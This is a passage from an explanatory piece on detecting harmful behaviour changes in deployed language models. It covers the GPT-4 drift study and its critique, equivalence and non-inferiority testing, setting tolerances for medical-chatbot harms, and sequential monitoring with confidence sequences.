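| Visual puzzles (467), exact match | up about 2 points | up about 2 points |

(A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits leads to 1. The study is inconsistent about GPT-3.5's March score on primes, which it also gives as 56.8%.)

Chen and colleagues also ran a small null test, comparing two runs of the same version of GPT-3.5 on the opinion survey. The March runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers and the June runs on 7.0%. Between the two versions, 27% of answers changed, which is more than randomness in the replies can explain.

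The first draft, released in July 2023, covered only four tasks. Its most striking result was that GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of a list of 500 numbers in March but only 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Some headline writers asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that this reading confused capability with behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from long and expensive initial training, which its developer doesn't repeat. Cheaper rounds of further training, called fine-tuning, then change how it responds and which capabilities it displays. A model can therefore stop answering a certain prompt correctly while still having the capability to do so.

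All 500 numbers on the list were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, so that no small factor made the answer obvious. They found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, while GPT-3.5 did the reverse. In their view, all four versions were equally bad at the task. Even when GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, it usually listed the possible factors and then said that none of them divided the number, without doing the divisions.

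Their second objection was that the draft counted programs as failures when they came with formatting marks around them. The June version of GPT-4 tended to add these marks, which are helpful in a chat window but stop the text from running as it stands. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the software engineer Simon Willison made the same complaint.

Chen and colleagues revised the study in August 2023 in response to the critique. They added 500 composite numbers to the prime test, and the fall from 84.0% to 51.1% comes from this expanded test. They also rescored the programs after removing everything that wasn't code. On that measure GPT-4 improved from 52% to 70%, and GPT-3.5 from 46% to 48%.

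The new prime test supports the critics on the June version, which called about 99% of all the numbers composite. The March result is less clear. The new composites came from the whole range between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites are even or end in 5. A rule that called those numbers composite and all the rest prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 used such a shortcut, but its score doesn't show that it could test for primes either, so the claim that it lost that ability is unsupported.

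The evidence doesn't support the claim that its programs got worse either. There is suggestive evidence that they got better, but with only 50 problems, a rise from 52% to 70% gives a z of about 1.9, just short of significance if the two sets of replies are treated as separate samples. The fall from 52% to 10% on the original measure gives a z of about −5, as far from zero as in the million-reply comparison of limericks. That drop was large as well as significant, but most of it came from a few formatting marks.

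The claim in the title, that behaviour changed, still holds. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted it and reproduced one of the main findings, that the June version of GPT-4 ignored the instruction to "think step by step" on the prime test. The average reply on that test shrank from 638 characters in March to about 4 in June. The same thing happened on the happy numbers test, which the first draft had not included. GPT-4's March score of 83.6% on happy numbers is hard to attribute to guessing, because it scored only 27% when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning. The fall to 35.2% in June was therefore a real loss for anyone who kept using the same prompt, but it doesn't show that a different prompt would have failed too. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same capability.

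Some of the other large changes were just as superficial. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to put a yes-or-no answer in square brackets, and the share of replies that followed the instruction exactly fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version still used the brackets but consistently capitalised the first letter. Formatting also explained part of GPT-4's apparent gain on the Wikipedia questions. Its earlier score of 1.2% was low partly because some replies contained the right answer in a format that the surrounding software couldn't read.

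The two sides disagreed less than the headlines implied. Zou told Scientific American that it is very difficult to say in general whether either model is getting better or worse. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Zaharia confirmed that the study did not accuse OpenAI of degrading the model on purpose. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that performance on some tasks might get worse even though most measures had improved. The study later appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review* (Price, 2024).

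A change in a model's behaviour can be dangerous even if its capabilities haven't changed. If a health chatbot stops telling people with chest pain to go to hospital, its users are in danger even if the model would still give the right advice in response to a better prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about software that breaks when the model underneath it changes. Their critique shows that the study had not found a loss of ability, but neither the critique nor the study measured whether the changes harmed anyone.

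The sensitive questions, which the models were supposed to decline, come closest to measuring safety, and the smaller change on them may be more worrying. GPT-4 directly answered 16 fewer of the 100 questions in June, with a p-value of about 0.001 on an exact test. GPT-3.5 answered 8 instead of 2, with a p-value of about 0.10. Both tests treat the replies as separate samples. An operator who acted only on significant results would have noticed GPT-4's improvement but ignored GPT-3.5's possible deterioration.

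### When the average stays still

More data would eventually settle the question for GPT-3.5. But more data can't reveal a harmful change when the test measures something that hasn't changed. For example, average performance can stay the same while the system gets much worse for some users.

Suppose the health company has experts check 20,000 replies a month, of which 1,000 answer parents' questions about small children. After an update, advice for adults gets slightly better and advice about children gets much worse.

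| Questions about | Replies | Harmful in March | Harmful in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19,000 | 760 (4.0%) | 665 (3.5%) |
| Small children | 1,000 | 40 (4.0%) | 135 (13.5%) |
| Everyone | 20,000 | 800 (4.0%) | 800 (4.0%) |

The overall difference is zero, so z is zero, and it would stay close to zero even with 20 million replies. A separate test of the questions about children gives a z of about 7.6. The data already contain very strong evidence of the problem, but the company misses it by combining the two groups.

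A dangerous change can go undetected when a company combines several qualities into one score. If a chatbot's ratings for clarity, politeness, accuracy and brevity each rise by 2 points and its rating for recognising emergencies falls by 8, the average of the five is unchanged. Giving emergencies more weight would reveal the fall, but the company would first have to decide how much recognising emergencies matters relative to qualities like politeness. Reporting the five ratings separately would show the fall without requiring that decision.

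Changes in individual answers can also cancel out in an average. On the medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points between March and June 2023, but Chen and colleagues found that 27.9% of its answers had changed. Some of these probably went from one wrong answer to another. At most, about 14% of the questions went from right to wrong, offset by nearly as many that went from wrong to right. The average doesn't show whether the new mistakes involved trivial facts or fatal drug interactions.

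Splitting the data into smaller groups makes changes harder to detect. The company's 1,000 replies a month about children give the same minimum detectable change as its refusal test, about 2.8 points. If the company divides those replies into ten age bands of 100, the minimum rises to about 11.5 points in each band, and ten tests produce more false alarms than one. It makes more sense to choose a few groups in advance, based on who could suffer the worst harm, and to collect extra replies for them. The company also has to know which questions belong to which group. A parent who types "how much paracetamol is too much?" may never mention a child, and the company would then count the reply among those for adults.

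## How can a test respond only to changes large enough to matter?

An ordinary significance test has the null hypothesis that the change is exactly zero, which is almost never true of an update. *Practically significant change points in high dimension* (Quanz and Dette, 2025) quotes the statistician John Tukey, who thought it foolish to ask whether two effects differ, since they always do "in some decimal place". The solution is to make the null hypothesis that the change is no larger than the tolerance. More data then make the estimate more precise without making a trivial change look important.

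### Putting the tolerance into the hypothesis

Let D be the new version's true score minus the old version's, where higher scores are better, and let δ be the tolerance.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What the investigator can claim after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance | D = 0 | The score changed |
| Minimum-effect | −δ ≤ D ≤ δ | The score changed by more than the tolerance |
| Non-inferiority | D ≤ −δ | The score did not fall by as much as the tolerance |
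| Equivalence | D ≤ −δ or D ≥ δ | Any change, up or down, is smaller than the tolerance |

A minimum-effect test assumes an update is acceptable until the data show otherwise, so it suits an alarm that wakes an engineer at night. A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the update is unacceptable, so it suits a decision about whether to release it. When data are scarce, the investigator usually can't reject either null hypothesis, so the alarm doesn't go off and the update isn't released.

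A non-inferiority test is enough when only one direction of change is harmful, as with recognising emergencies. Refusals need an equivalence test, because a chatbot that refuses too little gives dangerous answers and one that refuses too much withholds help. The two limits can be different sizes. An operator might accept a rise of 3 percentage points in the refusal rate but a fall of only 1.

### Two one-sided tests

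The usual equivalence test comes from drug development, where a manufacturer may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the procedure to psychologists, who often report "no effect" when they have only failed to find one. The investigator runs two one-sided tests, one against each end of the tolerance:

z_low = (D̂ + δ) / SE and z_high = (D̂ − δ) / SE

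Here D̂ is the observed change and SE is its standard error. If z_low is above 1.645, the data rule out a fall of δ or more, with at most a 5% risk of error. If z_high is below −1.645, they rule out a rise of δ or more. The investigator declares equivalence only if both conditions hold. (Small samples need somewhat stricter cut-offs.)

Running two tests does not double the risk of a false declaration. If the score has really fallen by more than the tolerance, the investigator can make a false declaration only by passing the test against a fall, which happens at most 5% of the time. Having to pass the other test as well can only make the error rarer.

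A confidence interval gives the same answer. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% interval, D̂ ± 1.645 SE, lies entirely between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is one-sided and allows a 5% error rate.

Suppose the health company measures how often its chatbot recommends the right level of urgency. The score was 80% in March, and the company has set a tolerance of 5 points. The table shows three results it might get in April.

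| Observed drop | Replies each month | Standard error | 90% interval for the change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4,000 | 0.91 | −3.5 to −0.5 | Significant, but within tolerance |
| 4 points | 380 | 3 | −8.9 to +0.9 | Undecided |
| 8 points | 3,600 | 1 | −9.6 to −6.4 | Beyond tolerance |

The 2-point drop has an ordinary z of −2.2 and a p-value of 0.03, so the company can be fairly sure that the chatbot got worse. An engineer who looked only at that p-value would have raised an alarm. But z_low is (−2 + 5)/0.91, or 3.3, and z_high is −7.7, so the company can be even surer that the drop is smaller than 5 points.

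With the 4-point drop, z_low is 0.33. A true fall of 8 points fits these data as well as no fall, so the company needs more replies to draw a useful conclusion. For the 8-point drop, the minimum-effect test measures the drop from the 5-point tolerance instead of from zero. It gives (−8 + 5)/1 = −3, so the drop is significantly larger than the company's tolerance.

Another possible result is a 4-point drop with a standard error of 1, which has an interval from −5.6 to −2.4. The chatbot has clearly changed, but the company still can't tell whether the drop exceeds its tolerance. Lakens classifies results by whether they differ from zero and whether they are equivalent, which puts this drop in the same category as the 8-point drop. Adding the minimum-effect test separates the two.

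### The price of an answer

The closer the true change is to the tolerance, the more replies the company needs. If the chatbot hasn't changed, about 1,100 replies a month give an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points. For the same chance, the company needs about 2,300 if the true score has fallen by 2 points, and about 21,000 if it has fallen by 4.

Without this calculation, investigators can run a study that is unlikely to give an answer. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, examined Knopov's earlier comparison of two training methods, which used two runs of each. The average scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the test did not establish equivalence within a tolerance of 0.01. Given how much the runs varied, it had only about a 3% chance of doing so. Even if the methods were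 identical, an 80% chance would have required 12 runs of each.

*Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of AI agents that must follow policies, had the same problem with 15 tasks and a predeclared tolerance of 0.10 on the agents' reward. Four of the six variants failed the non-inferiority test only because their intervals were too wide. Two variants of the same configuration changed the reward by 0.133 in opposite directions, so 15 tasks were too few to show harm or its absence.

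### No detected harm is not evidence of safety

Many companies would release an update after a result like the 4-point drop with a standard error of 3, because no test had found any harm. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) calculates the risk of doing this for an update that lowers a score by 0.20, four times the tolerance, when the standard error is 0.10. A company that releases every update unless there is significant evidence of excess harm would release this one 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% of the time if it required a non-inferiority test.

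The first rule is more permissive when the data are noisy, because the test then rarely detects anything. It also becomes more permissive as the company checks more groups of users. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that improved the scores of 31 groups but lowered that of the last group slightly beyond the tolerance. With 512 examples per group and a Bonferroni correction for the 32 tests, the rule released the update in 99.7% of trials. The correction reduces false alarms, but the error to prevent here is missing a decline that exceeds the tolerance. A non-inferiority test on each group released the update in only 2.6% of trials, and it needed no correction because every group had to pass.

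That update was barely beyond its tolerance, so releasing it would do little damage. The stricter rule's more serious weakness is that good updates fail too. When Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a small program that recognises handwritten digits, they had only 35 to 37 test examples per digit and a tolerance of 3 points. Every update failed, even in an experiment where further training had raised average accuracy. With so few examples and a 5% error rate, the cautious bound they used lies about 41 points below the observed change, so no realistic improvement could have passed. When an update fails, the company keeps the old model, which is safe only if that model is still available and acceptable.

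### Relevant changes in a time series

Comparing March with April works if the company knows when a change could have happened. If the vendor may have altered the model on any day, the company has to estimate the date as well as the size of the change. Dette and Wied (2014), in *Detecting relevant changes in time series models*, developed a test for this situation. Their null hypothesis is that the means before and after an unknown date differ by no more than δ:

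H₀: |μ₁ − μ₂| ≤ δ against H₁: |μ₁ − μ₂| > δ

One reason to ignore small changes comes from economic forecasting, where an analyst who revises a model after every tiny shift in the data may spend more on the revisions than the better forecasts are worth.

The test uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Take n daily scores, and let s be the share of the record that has passed. For each s, calculate

U(s) = (sum of the scores so far − s × sum of all the scores) / n

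If the mean never changes, U stays close to zero. If it changes after a share t of the record, U grows steadily until that point and then shrinks back, and its peak is expected to be t(1 − t)(μ₁ − μ₂). Suppose the chatbot scores 80 for 60 days and 72 for the next 40. The total is 7,680, so after day 60 U is (4,800 − 0.6 × 7,680)/100, or 1.92, which is 0.6 × 0.4 × 8. The peak therefore shows when the change occurred. To estimate its size, Dette and Wied square U, average it over the whole record, multiply by 3/[t(1 − t)]², and subtract a small correction for noise. The result estimates the square of the change, and the test declares a relevant change if

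estimated squared change ≥ δ² + 1.645 τ/√n

where τ measures how noisy the estimate is. If individual days vary independently with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the estimates happen to be exactly right, the 8-point drop gives 64 on the left and about 49 on the right. The company would declare a relevant change. A 6-point drop gives 36 on the left and about 43 on the right, so the company would not, although the drop exceeds the tolerance. A 2-point drop gives 4, which is below δ² = 25 before any allowance for noise.

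To show that no relevant change has occurred, an investigator can swap the null and alternative hypotheses, as in an equivalence test. The method assumes a complete record with one abrupt change. Monitoring scores as they arrive requires further safeguards. *Change point analysis in non-stationary processes* (2018) covers gradual change by testing whether the mean ever differs from its starting value by more than a threshold.

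A company that tracks many scores also has to decide how to combine them. Suppose 99 of 100 topics stay the same and the score for chest pain falls by 20 points. One measure that Quanz and Dette consider squares the changes, averages them over all the topics, and takes the square root. This gives 2 points, well within a tolerance of 5. Their other measure averages only over the topics that changed, which gives 20 points. *Relevant change points in high dimensional time series* (2017) gives each score its own threshold instead of combining them. This suits safety work better because the company can set a much lower threshold for chest pain than for spelling.

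### Where does the tolerance come from?

None of these tests can supply δ. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) propose in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that a change in a language model should count as a "behavioral shift" only if it exceeds a threshold that depends on the measure and on how people use the model. In their example, three successive versions of a medical chatbot recommend immediate help in 85%, 90% and 20% of urgent cases. The threshold is 10 percentage points, so the 70-point fall counts as a shift but the 5-point rise does not.

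Almost any threshold would catch the fall from 90% to 20%. But a 10-point threshold would class a fall from 90% to 81% as negligible, although the chatbot would fail to tell 9 more people in every 100 with urgent symptoms to get help. A 5-point threshold would class it as a shift. Ciaperoni and colleagues chose 10 points for illustration and don't claim that it is safe. Their definition also compares measured scores directly, so an operator would still need one of the tests above to allow for sampling noise.

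The easiest way to set a tolerance is by convention, using a rule of thumb that is usually stated in standard deviations so that it fits any scale. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) mentions a common rule that 0.5 standard deviations is practically significant. That rule would have allowed 0.44 points on the study's five-point rating scale, but the researchers chose a stricter 0.25 points. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* used 0.1 standard deviations after its researchers looked for a better justification and found none. *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* used 0.6 standard deviations, and all its equivalence tests passed.

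These rules can be dangerous for rare harms. If a chatbot fails in 1% of conversations, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no record of failure is about 10 percentage points. A threshold of half a standard deviation would therefore let the failure rate rise from 1% to 6%. Even a threshold of a tenth of a standard deviation would let it double to 2%.

Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical reason to prefer a particular value can also fall back on the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect. With 100 people in each group, that is about 0.41 standard deviations. He admits that such a bound can't show an effect is too small to matter to anyone. As a safety rule it would be perverse, because a company that halved its sample size would be allowed a tolerance about 40% larger. Knopov and Shvai reject this fallback and define the tolerance as the smallest difference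 that would change a practical decision.

Measurement noise would often make even an unchanged system fail a test with a tolerance of zero. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a test for proposed changes to the software around an AI agent that works on credit cases. The new version may get wrong at most 0.5% of the cases that the old one got right. The limit is above zero because random variation alone can turn a right answer into a wrong one. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) sets a tolerance of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that.

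Noise limits how small a change the company can measure, but the tolerance should depend on how large a change users can bear. If a judge model's scores vary by 3 points from noise alone and a 1-point rise in missed emergencies would be unacceptable, the company needs to get a better judge or more data rather than raise the tolerance to 3 points.

**Expert judgement.** People who know the application can say what change would alter their decision. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justifies its 5-point tolerance in this way. Eight leading models were 30 to 48 points away from another group, so differences of less than 5 points among the eight would hardly affect which model a customer should choose. That argument is sensible for choosing a model, but it wouldn't justify the same tolerance if 5 points meant missing 5 more heart attacks in every 100.

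*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lets the deployer, the company that uses a model in its own product, judge how large a change has to be to matter, and requires a separate assessment for each category of risk. This is better than relying on the vendor, who can't know whether a 2-point change affects poetry or medical prescriptions. But experts can disagree or be wrong, and the threshold they agree on is still a guess unless someone compares it with what happens to users.

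**Observed outcomes.** Medical researchers use the minimal clinically important difference, the smallest change in a score that matters to patients. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from lower back pain. Patients mark their pain on a 100 mm line, and researchers also ask them whether they feel better. At a difference of 9 mm, patients say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal", so the threshold comes from a separate question and not from the scale itself.

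An AI company could try something similar, such as finding out how far its urgency score has to fall before more patients reach hospital late, but few operators have the records to do this. The 9 mm figure also describes what an individual patient notices, so an average change of less than 9 mm can still include patients who feel much worse.

**Expected cost.** Where the harm from a typical failure is known, an operator can estimate the total directly:

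expected extra harm = conversations × added failure rate × harm per failure

Then it can work backwards from the largest increase in harm it would accept. Unlike the other methods, this one accounts for the number of people affected, which can completely change the answer.

### Small changes at a large scale

Suppose an update raises a chatbot's failure rate by 0.1 percentage points. Over 10 million conversations, that causes 10,000 extra failures. If each failure is a clumsy sentence, hardly anyone will care. But if one failure in 100 delays treatment for a heart attack, 100 people will get treatment late. By most of the conventions above, the effect size is negligible in both cases.

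An operator who would accept at most ten late treatments could allow only 1,000 extra failures, so the tolerance would have to be 0.01 points. The next table compares several tolerances for a system that normally fails in 1% of conversations. The last column shows about how many replies are needed from each version for an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test if the system hasn't changed.

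| Basis for the tolerance | Tolerance | Extra failures allowed in 10 million conversations | Replies needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 5 points | 500,000 | Under 100 |
| A tenth of a standard deviation | 1 point | 100,000 | 1,200 |
| Noise allowance of half a point | 0.5 points | 50,000 | 4,900 |
| At most 100 late treatments | 0.1 points | 10,000 | 122,000 |
| At most 10 late treatments | 0.01 points | 1,000 | 12 million |

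The loosest tolerance takes very little testing, which gives a company a reason to prefer it. Testing the strictest requires more replies from each version than the chatbot has conversations. In that case the operator can concentrate the test on the most dangerous requests, have people review replies to those requests before users see them, or admit that it can't show the update to be safe. It shouldn't relax the tolerance just to make the test feasible.

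Large simulations can rule out new kinds of misbehaviour above quite low rates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a search for them in about 700,000 samples. If no new kind appears ten times or more, the researchers conclude that none has a true rate above 0.00286%. A kind with exactly that rate would appear about 20 times on average in a sample this size, and would appear fewer than ten times only about 0.5% of the time. Allowing for up to ten new kinds brings the total risk of error to 5%. The conclusion also depends on the search finding every kind that appears at least ten times. A kind just under the limit would still occur about 286 times in 10 million conversations. The limit follows from the sample size, so someone still has to decide whether 286 cases would be acceptable.

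The harm per failure is often the least certain number in the cost formula, and an operator may count its own legal costs but not its users' suffering. The formula also uses a single average, which hides the difference between many small harms and one catastrophe.

### Can a company choose a tolerance so that it passes?

Critics can fairly object that the tolerance is arbitrary, and that a company can pick whichever value gives the answer it wants. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ways to build a language model and found 5 of 10 pairs of models equivalent at a tolerance of 0.02 on the measure of prediction error, and all 10 equivalent at 0.03. Knopov and Shvai compared two training settings on a language task and found that the accuracies differed by 0.84 points, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.01. The settings were equivalent at a tolerance of 2 points but not at 1 point,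 because the top of the interval was 0.01 points over the limit.

Some researchers report the tightest tolerance their data would support instead of choosing one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own workings, does this. For the health company, that figure would be about 3.5 points after the 2-point drop and 8.9 after the undecided one. It is a useful summary of the evidence, and nobody can adjust it to get a better verdict, but it can't show whether the change is acceptable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of what happens when a judge model is updated, treats its own figures of this kind as limits on how large an effect could be, not as proof of equivalence. One was 0.427 standard deviations, which the study describes as too wide to support any conclusion. Quanz and Dette suggest that analysts who can't settle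 on a threshold try several values or derive one from a confidence interval, but a threshold derived from the observed change can't serve as an independent standard for judging it.

Leaving out the tolerance is also an arbitrary choice, because an ordinary significance test then sets it at zero, which hardly anyone would defend. Stating a tolerance at least lets critics dispute it. The company should record the tolerance and the reason for it before collecting the data, and should set stricter limits for more severe harms. Publishing the interval lets readers apply their own standards. Someone who would tolerate a drop of only 3 points can see from the range of −3.5 to −0.5 that the 2-point drop doesn't pass, whatever the company concluded.

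A company can still choose a lax tolerance when it has to fix the number in advance, so someone who doesn't profit from the release should have a say in it. A company can also keep a strict tolerance and test one candidate after another until one passes. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly beyond the tolerance, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. A Bonferroni correction reduced this to 3.0%.

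Even valid tests can let a system deteriorate if they compare each version only with the one before. A chatbot that loses 2 points a month would stay within a monthly tolerance of 5 points and still lose 24 points in a year. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with the same fixed reference, or limiting the sum of all the drops. The simplest choice for the health company would be to keep the March replies and compare every later month's replies with them.

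## How can a live system be watched continuously for changes that matter?

Each test so far produces one result after a fixed number of replies. A live chatbot replies all day, and a company that waits until the end of the month to test may learn of a harmful change weeks late. Testing more often increases the chance of a false alarm. If the health company runs an independent test at the 5% level every day, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

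The company could instead add each day's replies to all the earlier ones and test the whole collection. Successive tests then share most of their data, so their results tend to agree, and the risk of a false alarm over 30 days is a little under 30%. But the risk keeps growing, and if the testing continues, an unchanged system will eventually produce a "significant" result. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated this with simulated data whose true average never changed. When they checked an ordinary lower bound with a 10% error rate once, at a sample size chosen beforehand, its error rate stayed within 10%. When they recalculated the bound as data arrived, the share of runs in which it was wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

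Dividing the 5% by 30 controls the risk for one month, but the company plans to keep testing after that. It could allot half of the 5% to the first test, a quarter to the second, and keep halving, but by the 30th test the cut-off would be about 0.00000000005. If the cut-off instead shrank with the square of the number of tests, it would still be only about 0.00003 by then. These corrections waste power because they ignore the overlap between the tests.

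### Confidence sequences and betting

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid at one sample size fixed in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new reply, and the probability that all of them contain the true value is at least 95%. The company can therefore check the results as often as it likes and use them to decide whether to continue. However, each interval is wider than an ordinary one would be at the same sample size.

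One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim that the system is fine. Suppose the company accepts a failure rate of 3%. It starts with an imaginary stake of $1 and has a doctor check replies one at a time. After each failure it multiplies the stake by 2, and after each success by 0.94/0.97, or about 0.969. If the true rate is exactly 3%, the average multiplier is

0.03 × 2 + 0.97 × (0.94/0.97) = 0.06 + 0.94 = 1

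so the game is fair. If the rate is below 3%, the company loses money on average.

The company raises the alarm when the stake reaches $20. In a fair game that starts with $1, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Otherwise a gambler could plan to stop at $20 and expect to finish with more than $1, which a fair game doesn't allow. This bound, known as Ville's inequality (1939), limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% over the whole life of the monitor.

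If the true failure rate is 6%, the logarithm of the stake grows by an average of 0.06 × ln 2 + 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.97), or about 0.012, per reply. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so the alarm goes off after about 250 replies on average. (The actual wait is slightly longer on average, because the last failure usually carries the stake past $20.) The bet performs very differently at other failure rates.

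| True failure rate | What usually happens to the stake | Replies until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Shrinks | At most a 5% chance of any alarm |
| 4% | Shrinks slowly | No alarm in about half of all runs |
| 5% | Grows slowly | About 620 |
| 6% | Grows | About 250 |
| 10% | Grows quickly | About 70 |

The bet is too large to detect a rise to 4%, because the losses on successful replies outweigh the gains on failures. A smaller bet, with multipliers of 4/3 and 0.96/0.97, would detect that rise in about 1,900 replies. Nobody knows the new rate in advance, so practical methods adjust the bet as replies come in. The guarantee still holds as long as each bet depends only on earlier replies.

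A change that comes late takes longer to detect. If the chatbot fails at exactly the accepted 3% rate for 1,000 replies, the stake typically falls to less than a hundredth of a cent. If the rate then rises to 6%, the stake has to recover first, and the alarm takes about 1,050 replies instead of 250. To remedy this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every reply and raising the alarm when any of them reaches its threshold. This method has a weaker guarantee against false alarms. With a threshold of $20 for each test, it guarantees only that a false alarm takes at least 20 replies on average. With a threshold of $10,000, the average is at least 10,000 replies, and the monitor still detects a doubling of the failure rate within about 760 replies.

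### Testing for harmful shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas wanted an alarm that sounds only when a change in conditions makes a system perform worse. If two groups of inputs are distinct enough, for example, a model can separate them equally well whether the first makes up 70% of the data or 30%. A test for any change in the inputs would raise an alarm when that share shifted, and someone might retrain the model unnecessarily.

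Their method starts with a loss, which is a number for how bad each output is. For the health company, the loss could be 1 if a doctor judges a reply harmful and 0 otherwise. The source risk is the average loss under the original conditions. The running risk is the average expected loss over every reply since monitoring began:

running risk after t replies = (expected loss of reply 1 + … + expected loss of reply t) / t

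The null hypothesis is that the running risk never exceeds the source risk by more than the tolerance. Both risks are unknown, so the method estimates each with an allowance for error. It calculates an upper confidence bound U on the source risk once, from labelled data collected earlier. It then updates a lower bound L on the running risk from a confidence sequence, and raises the alarm when

L > U + tolerance

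If the company allows a 2.5% chance that U is wrong and a 2.5% chance that L is ever wrong, the risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. With a suitable confidence sequence, this guarantee holds however the live data drift. It requires a loss with known limits, independent observations and true labels for the live replies, although the labels may arrive late. The company would therefore do better to sample replies at random, with only one from each conversation. If doctors checked only the replies that customers complained about, L would describe those replies rather than the whole service.

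The threshold depends heavily on the choice of bound. Suppose doctors find 30 harmful replies among 1,000 before launch. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that ignores how much the losses vary, gives a U of 7.3%. An exact calculation for yes-or-no data gives 4.3%. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the lower bound on the running risk would have to pass 9.3% in the first case and 6.3% in the second.

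Podkopaev and Ramdas found the same pattern in simulations with 1,000 labelled source examples, a tolerance of 5 points and up to 2,000 new observations. Bounds that adapted to the variance detected harmful shifts more often and sooner. They then tested an image classifier trained on clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently cause harm beyond the tolerance. Shifting and distorting them did, although that alteration looks the mildest to people. In another experiment, a model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog made the sets miss the right label too often.

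The running risk can be slow to reveal a harmful change because it averages over the whole past. Say the chatbot gives 10,000 replies with a harmful rate of 3%, and then the rate jumps to 10%. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the limit is 5%, and the running risk doesn't reach it until 4,000 replies after the jump. By then the chatbot has given about 400 harmful replies since the jump, compared with 120 at the old rate, and the lower bound needs still more data to confirm that the risk has crossed the limit. A short harmful episode may end before the average crosses the limit at all. Restarting the average regularly would help, but the company would have to divide its 5% false-alarm probability among the restarts.

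### When the labels are missing

Labels can be hard to get, because doctors' time is expensive and some outcomes take months to appear. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with a second model, the error estimator, which predicts from an input how large the main model's error will be. Substituting these predictions directly for the true errors works poorly when the estimator is inaccurate, so the method uses them only to separate inputs with large errors from the rest.

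The method uses two thresholds, both chosen on labelled data from before deployment. One defines a large error, and the other defines the predicted error at which the estimator flags an input. Of the pairs of thresholds for which at most 20% of the flags are false, the method uses the pair that catches the largest share of the large errors. After deployment, the monitor counts flags.

Suppose 10% of inputs were flagged before deployment, 8% because they were truly bad and 2% by mistake. If 18% are flagged now, the method subtracts the old 2% and concludes that at least 16% are bad, minus an allowance for sampling error. The false-alarm guarantee depends on this subtraction, so if mistaken flags have risen from 2% to 10% of inputs, the truly bad flagged inputs are still 8% of the total and the alarm may be false.

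Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held in only about half of the cases in their own data. The violations were small, often below one percentage point, and the researchers argue that errors of this size have very little effect. But an operator without labels can't measure the violation in its own system, and so can't know whether the guarantee applies.

The main experiments compared counting flags with averaging the predicted errors. The researchers made artificial shifts in four datasets by removing some groups from the training data and reintroducing them later. They also trained income-prediction models on US census data from one state in 2014 and applied them to other states and years.

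| Data | Method | Harmful shifts detected | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shifts | Counting flags | 83% | 11% |
| Artificial shifts | Averaging predicted errors | 67% | 41% |
| Census | Counting flags | 48% | 1.9% |
| Census | Averaging predicted errors | 1% | 19% |

For the artificial shifts, the researchers judged each method against a version of itself that had the true labels. Those versions classified 2,971 and 1,218 shifts as harmful, respectively, so the upper two rows are not directly comparable. The census rows share one standard, which counts any increase in error as harmful. Counting flags was clearly better on the census data, but it missed more than half of the harmful shifts. The estimators were weak, and in the artificial experiments they explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors.

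These results come from the more sensitive of two versions of the test, which tracks only the large errors that the estimator flags. This version can raise an alarm when errors move from unflagged inputs to flagged ones, even if the total hasn't changed. The stricter version, which tracks all large errors, had fewer false alarms but much less power, and it detected nothing on one of the four datasets.

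The estimator also uses only the inputs, so the number of flags stays the same in a case like the outdated drug dose. Detecting this kind of change requires some new labels.

### Correcting many cheap labels with a few good ones

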